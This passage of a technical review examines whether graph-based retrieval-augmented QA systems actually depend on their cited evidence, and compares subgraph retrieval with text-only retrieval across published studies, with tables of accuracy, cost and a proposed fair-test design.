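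They also tested three other systems. An "evidence-first" agent had to submit its evidence for validation before it could answer. A "visited-only" agent could cite only entities it had visited. The fourth system retrieved part of the graph in one step, without an agent. The table shows the share of the 25 questions that each answered correctly:

| Change to the graph | Agent | Evidence-first | Visited-only | No agent |
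|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 80% | 72% | 60% |
| Cited entities removed | 36% | 32% | 40% | 28% |
| Random entities removed | 84% | 76% | 80% | 59% |
| Only cited entities kept | 68% | 28% | 24% | 48% |
| All entities kept, but only cited ones' text readable | 72% | 60% | 64% | 60% |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 68% | 68% | 60% | 56% |
| Text and details of visited but uncited entities hidden | 72% | 60% | 52% | 40% |

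The cited entities clearly mattered. When they were missing, the ordinary agent lost 13 of its 19 correct answers and gained three. With random removal, it lost only one and again gained three. Random removal may have been too mild a control, though, because the paper describes it in one place as removing entities and in another as removing passages of text.

When only the cited entities remained, the ordinary agent lost five correct answers and gained three, a difference that could easily be chance on 25 questions. The evidence-first agent lost 13 of its 20 correct answers and gained none, so its citations left out something it needed, even though it had to submit evidence before answering.

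Terrenzi and colleagues attribute the loss to the removal of context that the agent had picked up while exploring. In support of this, the evidence-first agent recovered to 60% when it could see the names and connections of uncited entities but not read their text. There are simpler explanations too. A two-hop chain has three nodes, and this agent cited 1.8 entities on average, so some citations may have been incomplete. The agent also had to search again from the start, and removing an entity can cut off the route to the evidence even if the answer doesn't use that entity.

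It is also unclear why the ordinary agent was affected so much less by the same restriction. It may have filled gaps from memory. Excluding the five questions the model could answer alone doesn't rule this out, since the model may be able to recall one fact in a chain but not the whole answer.

Each question is worth four percentage points, so the ordinary agent's apparent gain from random removal is only two questions. The paper doesn't report how much the answers vary when the same agent runs again on an unchanged graph.

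The paper's baseline results also appear to mix two sets of questions. Text-only retrieval scored 56.7%, which fits 17 correct answers out of 30, while the graph systems' scores fit a set of 25 questions. Text-only retrieval could have scored from 48% to 68% on those 25, depending on how many of the five excluded questions it got right. The results therefore don't show how much better the agent was than text-only retrieval.

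### Scoring every node and edge

Several methods make many small changes to the cited evidence and score each part separately, because removing all the evidence at once doesn't show which part mattered.

Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, remove one node or edge at a time from the retrieved subgraph. If $a_0$ is the original answer and $a_p$ the answer without part $p$, its importance is

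$$\text{Imp}(p) = 1 - \text{sim}(a_0, a_p)$$

where $\text{sim}$ compares the embeddings of the two answers. The method then divides every score by the highest one for that question. It merges duplicate nodes first, so that deleting "Watson" doesn't leave the same facts under "Dr. Watson". An earlier system, *KGRAG-Ex* (2025), also removes whole sub-paths.

Li and colleagues tested XGRAG on questions about stories and trivia, using models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Removing nodes identified the important parts with an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for an older method that removes words from retrieved text. Removing edges scored 0.52.

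These scores don't measure dependence, because Li and colleagues counted a node or edge as truly important if its text resembled the model's own answer. In the Gregory example, "saint" would count as important and Vrtanes probably wouldn't, although the answer can't be derived without him. Dividing by the highest score also means that some node would get a score of 1 even if the model answered from memory and its wording changed slightly between runs.

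KG-SMILE removes random groups of triples instead. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, use 20 such removals per question and fit a linear model to the results. In simplified form,

$$s_i \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the original answer and the answer in run $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if triple $j$ was present in that run and 0 if it wasn't. A large $\beta_j$ means that the answer tended to stay the same when triple $j$ was there.

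Removing groups of triples helps with redundant evidence, because some runs will remove both copies of a fact. But a linear model can't distinguish two alternative facts from two facts that are both necessary. If each triple is missing from half the runs, both get a coefficient of 0.5 in either case. Removing triples one at a time does distinguish the cases, since the answer changes only if both facts are necessary, but it makes the alternative facts look irrelevant.

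The KG-SMILE evaluation used ten questions about a diabetes graph, each with a list of the nodes that ought to matter. KG-SMILE ranked a listed node above an unlisted one 87.8% of the time when the model's temperature, which controls randomness, was 0, and 74.4% when it was 1. Dependence tests should therefore use the lowest temperature available. As with XGRAG, the comparison shows whether the scores match people's expectations, but a model that answers from memory may not use the expected nodes.

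Two other results need caution. The linear model fits the data almost perfectly, but any linear model can do that if it has at least as many coefficients as runs. The paper's text gives correlations of 0.933 and 0.070 between its scores and the language model's accuracy at the two temperatures, but the accompanying table gives 0.976 and 0.846.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, score whole documents. Their system removes each of ten retrieved documents in turn and measures how much the answer's words and citations change, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It then gives each document one of four labels:

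| | Score at or above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

On 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, the system answered 53.53% correctly and scored 71.55% for citing the expected documents. These figures don't measure whether the cited documents influenced the answers, because Faizan and Alharthi turned off the document removals for the full run. Testing ten documents takes about 11 model runs per question, or more than 81,000 in total.

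Faizan and Alharthi's evidence on influence is one example, a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model cited the two expected documents, but the test labelled only one of them "used" and labelled seven uncited documents "uncited influential". Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers reinforced the answer. However, the average influence score was 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any document changed nearly all the wording or citations. The threshold for influence is also normally the median score for the question, so at least half of the documents count as "influential" however little they matter. A test that compared only the final answer, "yes", would be easier to interpret.

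Researchers can also look inside the model instead of changing its input. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin et al., 2026) traces how retrieved text affects the answer through the model's layers, but this requires access to the model's weights.

### Finding the first stage that failed

If an answer doesn't depend on the graph, the cause may lie before the model reads anything. *TRIAGE* proposes five checks in a fixed order, so that the first failure shows where to look:

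1. Are the entities named in the question in the graph?
2. Did the search retrieve them?
3. Does a path in the retrieved subgraph connect them?
4. Does the answer state the relations between its entities as the subgraph does?
5. Are the entities in the answer in the subgraph?

The first three checks run before the model answers, so a system can search again or warn the reader. The paper uses the example of asking whether the director of *Inception* also directed *Interstellar*. The search retrieves both films but finds no path between them, because the graph has separate nodes for "Christopher Nolan" and "Chris Nolan". The third check fails, and merging the two nodes fixes the problem.

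The paper tests the approach on 96 artificial questions of the form "how are X and Y related?", using five search methods, for 480 runs. When the search retrieved fewer than half of the question's entities, the subgraph contained the complete answer in 44% of runs, but the model answered correctly in 77%. When the search retrieved all of the entities, the subgraph contained the complete answer in 98% of runs and the model answered correctly in 91%. So in at least 33% of the runs in the first group, the model answered correctly even though the subgraph did not contain the complete answer.

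*TRIAGE* concludes that a capable model can answer from memory when the search fails, which hides the failure. That is probably right, but the scoring exaggerates the effect. A subgraph counted as complete only if it contained every entity in the correct answer, while the model's answer counted as correct if it named just one. Some answers may therefore have come from an incomplete subgraph rather than memory. The experiment also didn't test the model without a graph, which would have measured memory directly.

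The checks also miss a common failure, a broken chain, when the question names only one entity. The third check then passes as soon as the search retrieves that entity. Without T2, the chain for the Gregory question is broken, but the question would still pass the first three checks. The fourth check doesn't apply to a one-word answer such as "saint", and the fifth passes because "saint" is in the subgraph. To detect the gap in such questions, a builder needs the required triples or a formal query.

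### A minimum test set

A builder can start with about 50 questions typical of the system's real use, with the required triples marked by hand. Short answers are best, because a program can compare them without another model. With the retrieved subgraph held fixed, each question needs nine calls:

| Run | Calls |
|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 1 |
| Same prompt again | 1 |
| No facts and no grounding instruction | 1 |
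| Cited edges removed | 1 |
| Same number of uncited edges removed, chosen at random three times | 3 |
| Only cited edges kept | 1 |
| One cited fact changed | 1 |

That makes 450 calls for 50 questions. Methods that score every triple separately would need far more calls for long lists. With SubgraphRAG's 200 triples, they would take 201 calls per question, or about 10,000 for all 50. They make more sense for investigating a few puzzling answers.

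Each run of an agent takes many calls. Hong and colleagues measured 22.6 calls per question for Think-on-Graph. At that rate, the eight runs that use the graph would take about 180 calls per question, or 9,000 for the set. A test could use fewer calls by saving the evidence that the agent collected and rerunning only the final answer, with a full search on perhaps ten questions.

Dependence is clearest when the answer stays the same after the random removals, changes after the cited edges are removed, and matches the changed fact. If the answer stays the same after the cited edges are removed and doesn't match the changed fact, it probably came from the model's memory, provided that no other edge supports it. If the answer changes when only the cited edges remain, the builder should look for a required triple that the model failed to cite.

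Fifty questions are enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 36% and 84% in Terrenzi and colleagues' results, but too few to measure precisely how often a model answers from memory when that rate is small. If five of 50 answers ignore the changed fact, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. Abbas and colleagues had 426 usable cases for Qwen2.5-7B, and their estimate of 8.2% still had a range of 6.0% to 11.2%.

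The builder should repeat the tests after changing the model or the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B had a memory rate of 15.7% in the same study, almost twice that of the similarly sized Qwen model. The memory rate also varied with the prompt, rising from 5.4% with no worked examples to 12.6% with four.

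## Comparing subgraph retrieval with text-only retrieval

An answer can cite its subgraph correctly and depend on it, yet still be worse than the answer the same model would give from five ordinary text passages. Passages also take much less work to prepare. Published comparisons of subgraph and text-only retrieval seem to contradict one another, mostly because they compare different things.

### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

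An existing graph, such as Wikidata or a drug database, usually holds facts that the available documents don't. If retrieving from the graph beats text search, the extra facts may be the whole reason.

A graph extracted from documents contains at best what the documents say, minus whatever the extraction program lost. It can outperform text-only retrieval only by making the right facts easier to find or combine.

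The word "GraphRAG" adds to the confusion. It is the name of a Microsoft system and also of a whole family of methods, which give the model very different things to read:

| System | How it searches | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global mode | Matches the question to large communities | Summaries written in advance by a language model |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local mode | Matches the question to entities | The entities' neighbourhoods and reports on small communities |
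| LightRAG | Turns the question into keywords, then searches for entities and relations | Matching entities and relations, their neighbours and related text |
| HippoRAG and HippoRAG 2 | Spreads relevance through the graph from matching entities | Passages |
| PathRAG | Turns the question into keywords, then looks for paths between matching nodes | Paths written out as text |

HippoRAG ranks passages using personalized PageRank, which simulates a random walk along the graph's edges that repeatedly jumps back to the question's entities. Passages linked to the most visited nodes rank highest.

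Results for community summaries provide almost no evidence about retrieving connected subgraphs. HippoRAG's results show whether a graph helps to find passages, but its reader still gets passages to check rather than a subgraph.

### When the graph already exists

*Is GraphRAG Needed?* (Chen, Razkenari and colleagues, 2026) compared nine set-ups on a biomedical collection with 8.1 million relations from PrimeKG between about 129,000 entities, each with a text description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the evidence to list entities as answers to each question, and Hit@1 scores only the first entity listed.

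| Evidence | Hit@1 |
|---|---|
| Subgraphs only | 0.138 |
| Descriptions and a graph extracted from them | 0.560 |
| Agent searching descriptions and the existing graph | 0.606 |
| Descriptions only | 0.615 |
| Descriptions, with a reworded query and re-sorted results | 0.624 |
| Descriptions and subgraphs of the existing graph | 0.642 |
| Agent that can also reword queries and re-sort results | 0.651 |
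| Agent searching descriptions only | 0.688 |
| Descriptions with each entity's direct relations appended | 0.697 |

The best set-up appends each entity's direct relations to its description and then uses ordinary text search, with no graph search. Adding the relations clearly helped, and this was the simplest way to use them. The scores are consistent with a test of 109 questions, which would put this set-up only six questions ahead of descriptions with subgraphs.

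The very low score for subgraphs alone reflects a crude selection method. The program followed edges up to two hops from each entity the model recognised in the question, and stopped at 100 paths. The graph has about 63 relations per entity, so 100 paths can easily miss the answer. A Steiner tree or a trained selector might do much better.

Retrieving more evidence didn't reliably help. When Chen and colleagues allowed 500 paths and 20 subgraphs per question, the share of correct entities present in the evidence rose from 77.5% to 83.5%, but Hit@1 fell from 0.642 to 0.606. The model identified only 47.9% of the correct entities. On average, the entities it found appeared 10.5% of the way through the evidence, and those it missed appeared 36.8% of the way through. Canedo found that the order of triples made no difference with up to 200 triples, but Chen and colleagues' prompts were much longer,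 averaging 54,300 tokens.

One of their changes is easy to copy. If several relations connect the same two entities, the program writes their names once and lists the relations between them. Together with removing duplicates, this cut the prompt from 49,100 tokens to 23,000 and reduced the number of correct answers by one.

### When the graph comes from the same text

*Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* compares G-Retriever with retrieving text passages. A program extracted a graph from 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles on Latin American culture, and a small Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions about the articles.

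| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.17% |
| Steiner-tree subgraph, as text | 73.10% |
| Top triples, chosen separately | 75.60% |
| G-Retriever, with text and a trained graph vector | 89.71% |
| Passages | 93.38% |

G-Retriever comes within four points of the passage system's score while using 875 tokens of context instead of 2,814. But its vector was trained on questions from the same set, while the passage system had no such training. The subgraph text alone, which is the part of G-Retriever's evidence that a reader can inspect, scored 20 points below passages and slightly below separate triples. No test used an uninformative vector, like the constant that Di Francesco and colleagues used, so some of the vector's benefit may come just from practice with the question format.

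These questions each rely on a single article, which favours passages and gives a connected subgraph little to connect. Multi-hop questions should suit it better, but Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LinearRAG*, found the same pattern there. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers, and a model judged whether they were correct:

| Question set | No retrieval | G-Retriever | Five passages | LinearRAG |
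|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 66.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.4% | 27.1% | 43.0% | 63.7% |
| MuSiQue | 15.8% | 15.5% | 29.6% | 37.0% |
| Medical guidelines | 42.1% | 50.4% | 61.7% | 63.7% |

On the three multi-hop sets, G-Retriever did no better or only slightly better than the model without retrieval. GPT-4o-mini doesn't accept outside vectors, so this version of G-Retriever presumably used only the subgraph's text. LinearRAG, the paper's own system, links entities to the sentences and passages that mention them, without extracting relations. It uses those links to find passages for the model to read.

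Missing facts partly explain why retrieving triples works less well than retrieving text. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) used the same text chunks, embedding model and answering model for every method. On Natural Questions, which contains mostly one-hop questions typed into Google, F1 was 64.8 with passages and 34.3 with triples. On HotpotQA, the scores were 60.0 and 25.0. Only about 65% of the answer entities were in the extracted graph, so for roughly a third of the questions, no method of selecting triples could have retrieved the answer.

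Han and colleagues also don't equalise the number of tokens each system retrieves. They retrieve ten items by default. Ten of their chunks contain about 2,560 tokens, while ten triples would contain perhaps 150. The triple system also explores neighbourhoods, so its evidence may have been longer than that.

### Two results in favour of extracted subgraphs

Coll Tejeda, García López and Barcelona-Pons (2026), in *LiteRAG*, got better results by keeping a short description with each relation. Their system starts at nodes that match the question and spreads outward. It scores a step from node $u$ to its neighbour $v$, at hop $k$, as

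$$R = \text{sim}(q, v)\cdot d^{k}\cdot \frac{1}{1+\delta\,\omega\,\log(1+\deg v)}$$

and takes the step if $R$ reaches a threshold. The factor $d$ lowers the score with distance. The fraction lowers it for nodes with many edges ($\deg v$), and $\delta$ controls how strongly. The penalty is weaker if both nodes belong to the same community, because $\omega$ is then smaller. This should keep out hubs like "Canada". But the score also depends on how closely $v$ itself resembles the question, so a link like Vrtanes could be lost unless his node has a helpful description.

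On 160 expert-written questions about distributed-systems papers, LiteRAG scored 0.798 for quality and used 2,291 tokens per question, while plain text retrieval scored 0.775 and used 4,599. On UltraDomain, a public question set covering several fields, LiteRAG scored 0.801 and plain text retrieval scored 0.778. A language model's grade makes up 60% of the quality score, and similarity to a reference answer makes up the other 40%.

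LiteRAG's lead of 0.023 is small for this kind of measure, and its halved prompt length is the more reliable result. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) reports that biased model judges and questions unrelated to the documents had distorted earlier comparisons, and that three graph methods showed much smaller gains once both problems were addressed. Han and colleagues found that a model judging two summaries can change its preference when their order is swapped.

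Nishida, Munne and colleagues, in *Dissecting GraphRAG* (2026), show how much depends on the way a graph is built and cut up. Their questions ask for lists, such as every chemical that induces a given disease, and the score is the share of correct entities in the answer. On the biomedical set:

| Triples | Unit of retrieval | Written by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated by people | Communities | Language model | 11.7% |
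| Annotated by people | Each node with its direct neighbours | Language model | 33.5% |
| Annotated by people | Each node with its direct neighbours | Template | 56.7% |
| Extracted by a model | Each node with its direct neighbours | Template | 28.0% |

The top row is the usual Microsoft design, which did slightly worse than retrieving passages. The best version retrieves small connected subgraphs and lists their triples with a fixed template. The template did better than having a language model write the reports because it never leaves out a fact. It was also faster, producing all the reports for one set of communities in 0.3 seconds instead of 46 minutes.

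The paper's tables show that the 56.7% score came from triples annotated by people, although its text attributes the score to automatically extracted triples. With triples from GPT-4o-mini, the score halves. It is probably still higher than the score for passages, which was only slightly above 11.7%.

These questions suit a graph unusually well. Nishida and colleagues generated them from the annotated graph, and the biomedical two-hop questions have 40 correct answers on average. Unlike ten short passages, lists of triples can hold that many facts from that many articles. The score also doesn't penalize wrong entities in the answer.

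### Using a graph to find passages

The most consistent gains come from systems that search a graph and then give the model passages. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, tested seven graph-based systems on old novels and medical guidelines. HippoRAG 2 makes the fairest comparison because its prompts were about as long as those of plain retrieval (1,008 tokens and 879 on the novels). The table shows accuracy, with re-sorted results for plain retrieval:

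| Question type | Novels: plain | Novels: HippoRAG 2 | Medical: plain | Medical: HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | 60.9% | 60.1% | 64.7% | 66.3% |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9% | 53.4% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| Summaries | 51.3% | 64.1% | 65.8% | 63.1% |
| Creative writing | 38.3% | 48.3% | 60.6% | 68.1% |

Compared with text-only retrieval, using a graph makes little difference on questions about simple facts but improves scores on complex reasoning, by ten points on the novels and three on the guidelines. The benchmark's questions come from relations that a program extracted from the texts, which may favour graph methods.

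The other systems are harder to compare. According to the paper's tables, LightRAG used about 100,000 tokens per question on the novels and Microsoft's global mode used 331,000, but the paper's text gives much lower figures for both. LightRAG scored 49.1% on complex reasoning in the novels, six points above plain retrieval, but it used more than a hundred times as much text.

Zhuang and colleagues report that graph methods find more of the needed evidence but bring in more noise. They put the relevance of retrieved text at 36.86–54.61% for graph methods and 62.87% for plain retrieval. Their detailed results for evidence recall show that the gain is almost entirely in one kind of question:

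| Question type | Plain retrieval | LightRAG | HippoRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | 86.2% | 80.3% | 87.3% |
| Complex reasoning | 85.0% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| Summaries | 84.1% | 85.7% | 83.5% |
| Creative writing | 44.9% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

These figures match Xiang and colleagues' results for the medical guidelines to two decimal places, so the two papers report the same set of measurements.

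The relevance score is biased toward plain retrieval because Xiang and colleagues define it by how similar the retrieved text is to the question, which is also how plain retrieval chooses its passages. In the *Kafr Kasem* example, the passage about Alaouié's nationality would lower the score even though the answer needs that passage.

Han and colleagues' results for HippoRAG 2 are similar. It beat plain retrieval by three points on HotpotQA and lost by almost four on Natural Questions. On a set of questions about news articles, it correctly answered 49.9% of those about the order of events, compared with 30.7% for plain retrieval. But it recognised 85.7% of the questions that the articles couldn't answer, compared with 96.0% for plain retrieval and 19.3% for community summaries. With triples alone, the model recognised 98.7% of them, though it also got most of the answerable questions wrong,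 so it may simply have often declined to answer.

### Agents that search more than once

An agent that searches text repeatedly can find the director in one search and look up his nationality in the next, which might make a graph unnecessary. Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, set out to test this with several agents built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, the share of replies containing the correct answer was:

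| Way of searching | Text | Best graph method for each set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 25.2% | 52.4% | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 agent | 25.3% | 46.9% | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch agent | 33.0% | 64.6% | 31.6 |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 27.9% | 53.5% | 25.6 |

The text and graph systems searched different collections, so the gaps between them are less decisive than they look. The text system searched the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues used, which has 21 million chunks. The graph systems searched only the passages supplied with the test questions. For HotpotQA, that is ten paragraphs for each of 7,405 questions, or at most about 74,000. Finding the right paragraph is much easier in the smaller collection, with or without a graph.

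The figures are more useful for comparing agents over the same collection. GraphSearch, which splits a question into parts and checks whether the evidence is sufficient, improved the text results by eight points over a single search. Search-o1 did not change them. But the score rewards long replies, because the correct answer only has to appear somewhere in the reply. On HotpotQA, GraphSearch had an F1 of about 6 with either kind of search, which suggests its replies were very long.

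Chen and colleagues' agents searched the same descriptions, and adding the graph tool lowered their Hit@1 from 0.688 to 0.606 while doubling the number of tokens used. This result comes from one biomedical dataset, and the drop amounts to only nine questions, so it is still unclear whether agents make graphs unnecessary.

### What indexing and searching cost

To index text for ordinary retrieval, a program only has to embed it. Most graph methods also need a language model to read every document. Fan and colleagues measured these costs with GPT-4o-mini, per million tokens of source text:

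| System | Cost to build | Time to build | Context per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearRAG | $0 | 0.68 hours | 4,600 tokens |
| HippoRAG 2 | $2.85 | 1.19 hours | 3,229 tokens |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | $13.19 | 1.72 hours | 22,160 tokens |

LinearRAG's cost is zero because the figure covers only model charges, and LinearRAG finds entities with a small local program. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia has about 2.1 billion words, or roughly 2.8 billion tokens. At these rates, building HippoRAG 2 for the whole copy would cost about $8,000, and building Microsoft GraphRAG would cost about $37,000.

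G-Retriever is slow on extracted graphs. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Zhuang and colleagues found that it took 46 minutes to index the text, used 8.3 million model tokens and took 11.5 seconds per search. LinearRAG took about four minutes to index the same text and 0.09 seconds per search.

Shorter prompts can recover some of the indexing cost, but slowly. Coll Tejeda and colleagues put the cost per question at $0.0003 for LiteRAG and $0.0006 for plain text. LiteRAG uses Microsoft's indexing, which at Fan and colleagues' rate would cost about $6.60 for the 500,000 tokens of distributed-systems papers. At a saving of $0.0003 per question, the system would have to answer about 22,000 questions to repay that. Some of Microsoft's own search modes cost far more per question, at $0.068 for the global mode and $0.79 for DRIFT, which runs follow-up searches.

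*When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (2026) similarly recommends retrieval without a graph when money is short, even though this gave worse answers on UltraDomain.

### The same claim as triples and as sentences

Accuracy scores don't show how easily a reader can check an answer. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of a question about the nationality of the husband of Beatrice I, Countess of Burgundy. The expected answer is Germany. Here is the evidence in both forms, with the sentences shortened:

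| | Triples | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Her husband | (Beatrice I, spouse, Frederick Barbarossa) | Beatrice I became Holy Roman Empress by marrying Frederick Barbarossa. |
| His nationality | (Frederick Barbarossa, country of citizenship, Germany) | Princes at Frankfurt elected Frederick Barbarossa King of Germany in March 1152. |

The triples are quicker to check, because a program can look up both edges and confirm that they meet at the same node. With sentences, the reader has to notice that Barbarossa links them and decide whether both sentences refer to the same man, which would be harder with a common name like "John Smith". Real passages are also longer than these sentences, so the reader first has to find the relevant words.

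But the sentences contain details that the triples omit. According to the source, Barbarossa was elected king of Germany, which is an office, not a nationality. Richard of Cornwall, an Englishman, won the same title in 1257. "Germany" may still be the best answer, but readers need the sentence to see that it is an inference. A triple can also drop a condition or a nuance. Zhuang and colleagues point out that "Rachel reluctantly agreed to go running with Phoebe" doesn't fit into one triple without losing part of its meaning.

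A missing link is easier to see in a graph than in text. HippoRAG 2 retrieved one passage about Barbarossa's election and four irrelevant ones. None mentioned Beatrice's marriage, and the model answered "French". A reader would have to read all five passages to be sure the marriage was missing. In a subgraph, the reader would see that Beatrice had no edge to a husband.

### Returning edges with their sentences

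A system can show both forms together if it stores a source span for each edge:

```
Beatrice I -> spouse -> Frederick Barbarossa
   "Holy Roman Empress by marriage to Frederick Barbarossa"

Frederick Barbarossa -> country of citizenship -> Germany
   "elected King of Germany at Frankfurt"
```

The edges show how the facts connect, and the quotations let the reader judge each one. The model should get the quotations too. When Han and colleagues added source text to the retrieved triples, F1 rose from 34.3 to 50.3 on Natural Questions and from 25.0 to 42.6 on HotpotQA. Both scores were still well below the scores for ordinary passages, because no edge leads to the source of a fact that is missing from the graph.

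The system can cover these gaps by also searching the text. Nishida and colleagues tried two ways of combining passages with graph reports in a prompt that had room for ten items. Ranking both in a single list worked about as well as using the graph alone, while reserving five places for each worked worse. People had annotated the triples in their graph, so it had few gaps for passages to fill. Passages might help more with an automatically extracted graph.

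Sentences also use far fewer tokens than whole chunks. Twenty edges with their sentences might need 800 tokens, whereas twenty 256-token chunks would need more than 5,000. The reader should still be able to open the surrounding paragraph, since the next sentence may state a condition.

### A fair test

Most of the comparisons above change how a system finds evidence and what form the evidence takes at the same time. A better test would vary these separately:

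| | Given to the model as triples | Given to the model as passages |
|---|---|---|
| Found by similarity | Separate top triples | Text-only retrieval |
| Found through the graph | Connected subgraph | Passages ranked through the graph |

The study of Latin American culture covers three of these combinations, and on its questions the form of the evidence mattered far more than connectivity. HippoRAG 2's results suggest that the remaining combination, passages found through a graph, would be the strongest on multi-hop questions. A builder should also test two more conditions, one with edges and their sentences and one with no retrieval.

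Every arm of the comparison needs the same documents, answering model and instructions, because changing the instructions between arms led to Canedo's retracted finding. The best design runs every arm twice, once with the grounding instruction and once without.

Comparisons need to control prompt length just as carefully. *RAGRouter-Bench* (2026) gives plain, graph-based, combined and repeated retrieval the same limit of 8,000 tokens, and *RAFT* (2026) limits its baselines to 6,000. A shared limit helps, but one method may use all of it while another uses a tenth. Running each method at about 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens would show whether a graph helps only when the prompt has to be short.

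The test should report three scores:

- **Answers:** the share that are correct, and how often the model declines when the evidence is incomplete.
- **Evidence:** the share of required facts retrieved. To compare triples with passages, someone has to list the facts each question needs and mark the sentence that states each one. A triple counts only if it keeps any condition in that sentence.
- **Checking effort:** how long readers take to accept or reject an answer, and how often they are right. Some of the answers should contain planted errors, or a reader who accepts everything will look fast and accurate.

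The number of questions needed to compare two retrieval methods depends on the size of the difference to be detected. If the methods disagree on a fifth of the questions, about 150 questions are enough to detect a ten-point difference 80% of the time. Detecting a three-point difference at the same rate takes about 1,700.

None of the published comparisons meets all these conditions:

| Study | Same documents | Similar prompt length | No-retrieval score in main results |
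|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Yes | Same number of items | No |
| Xiang and colleagues | Yes | Only for HippoRAG 2 | No |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Yes | Same number of items | Yes |
| *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nishida and colleagues | Yes, but with triples annotated by people | Same number of chunks | Yes |
| Coll Tejeda and colleagues | Yes | No, the text prompts are longer | No |
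| Chen and colleagues | No, the existing graph adds facts | No | No |
| Fan and colleagues | No | Same number of items | No |

Each of the eight papers uses the same model to answer from text and from graphs, at least in its main comparisons. None of them measures how long readers take to check an answer, so they don't test the main argument for showing people a subgraph, which is that it lets them check an answer faster than passages do.

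### When to use each

Text-only retrieval is the better choice for questions that a single passage can answer. It is at least as accurate as the graph methods for these questions, is easy to set up, and keeps the original wording. It also suits rules and contracts, where omitting a condition can reverse the answer.

For multi-hop questions about a collection of documents, a builder should first try a system that uses a graph to find passages. LinearRAG is a good one to start with because it takes less processing, as it needs no relation extraction. If readers have to follow each step, the builder can also extract relations and show the edges with their sentences. This is worth the extra work when mistakes have serious consequences and people will actually check the answers.

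An extracted subgraph makes most sense for questions that require collecting many short facts, such as which chemicals two studies have both linked to a disease. The triples have to be good, so it is worth checking a few hundred by hand before building on them.

If a reliable graph already exists, the system should use it, because text search can't find facts that no document contains. The simplest option is to append direct relations to each entity's description, which may be enough. Subgraph retrieval is more useful when answers need several hops or when users need to see exactly which records an answer came from.
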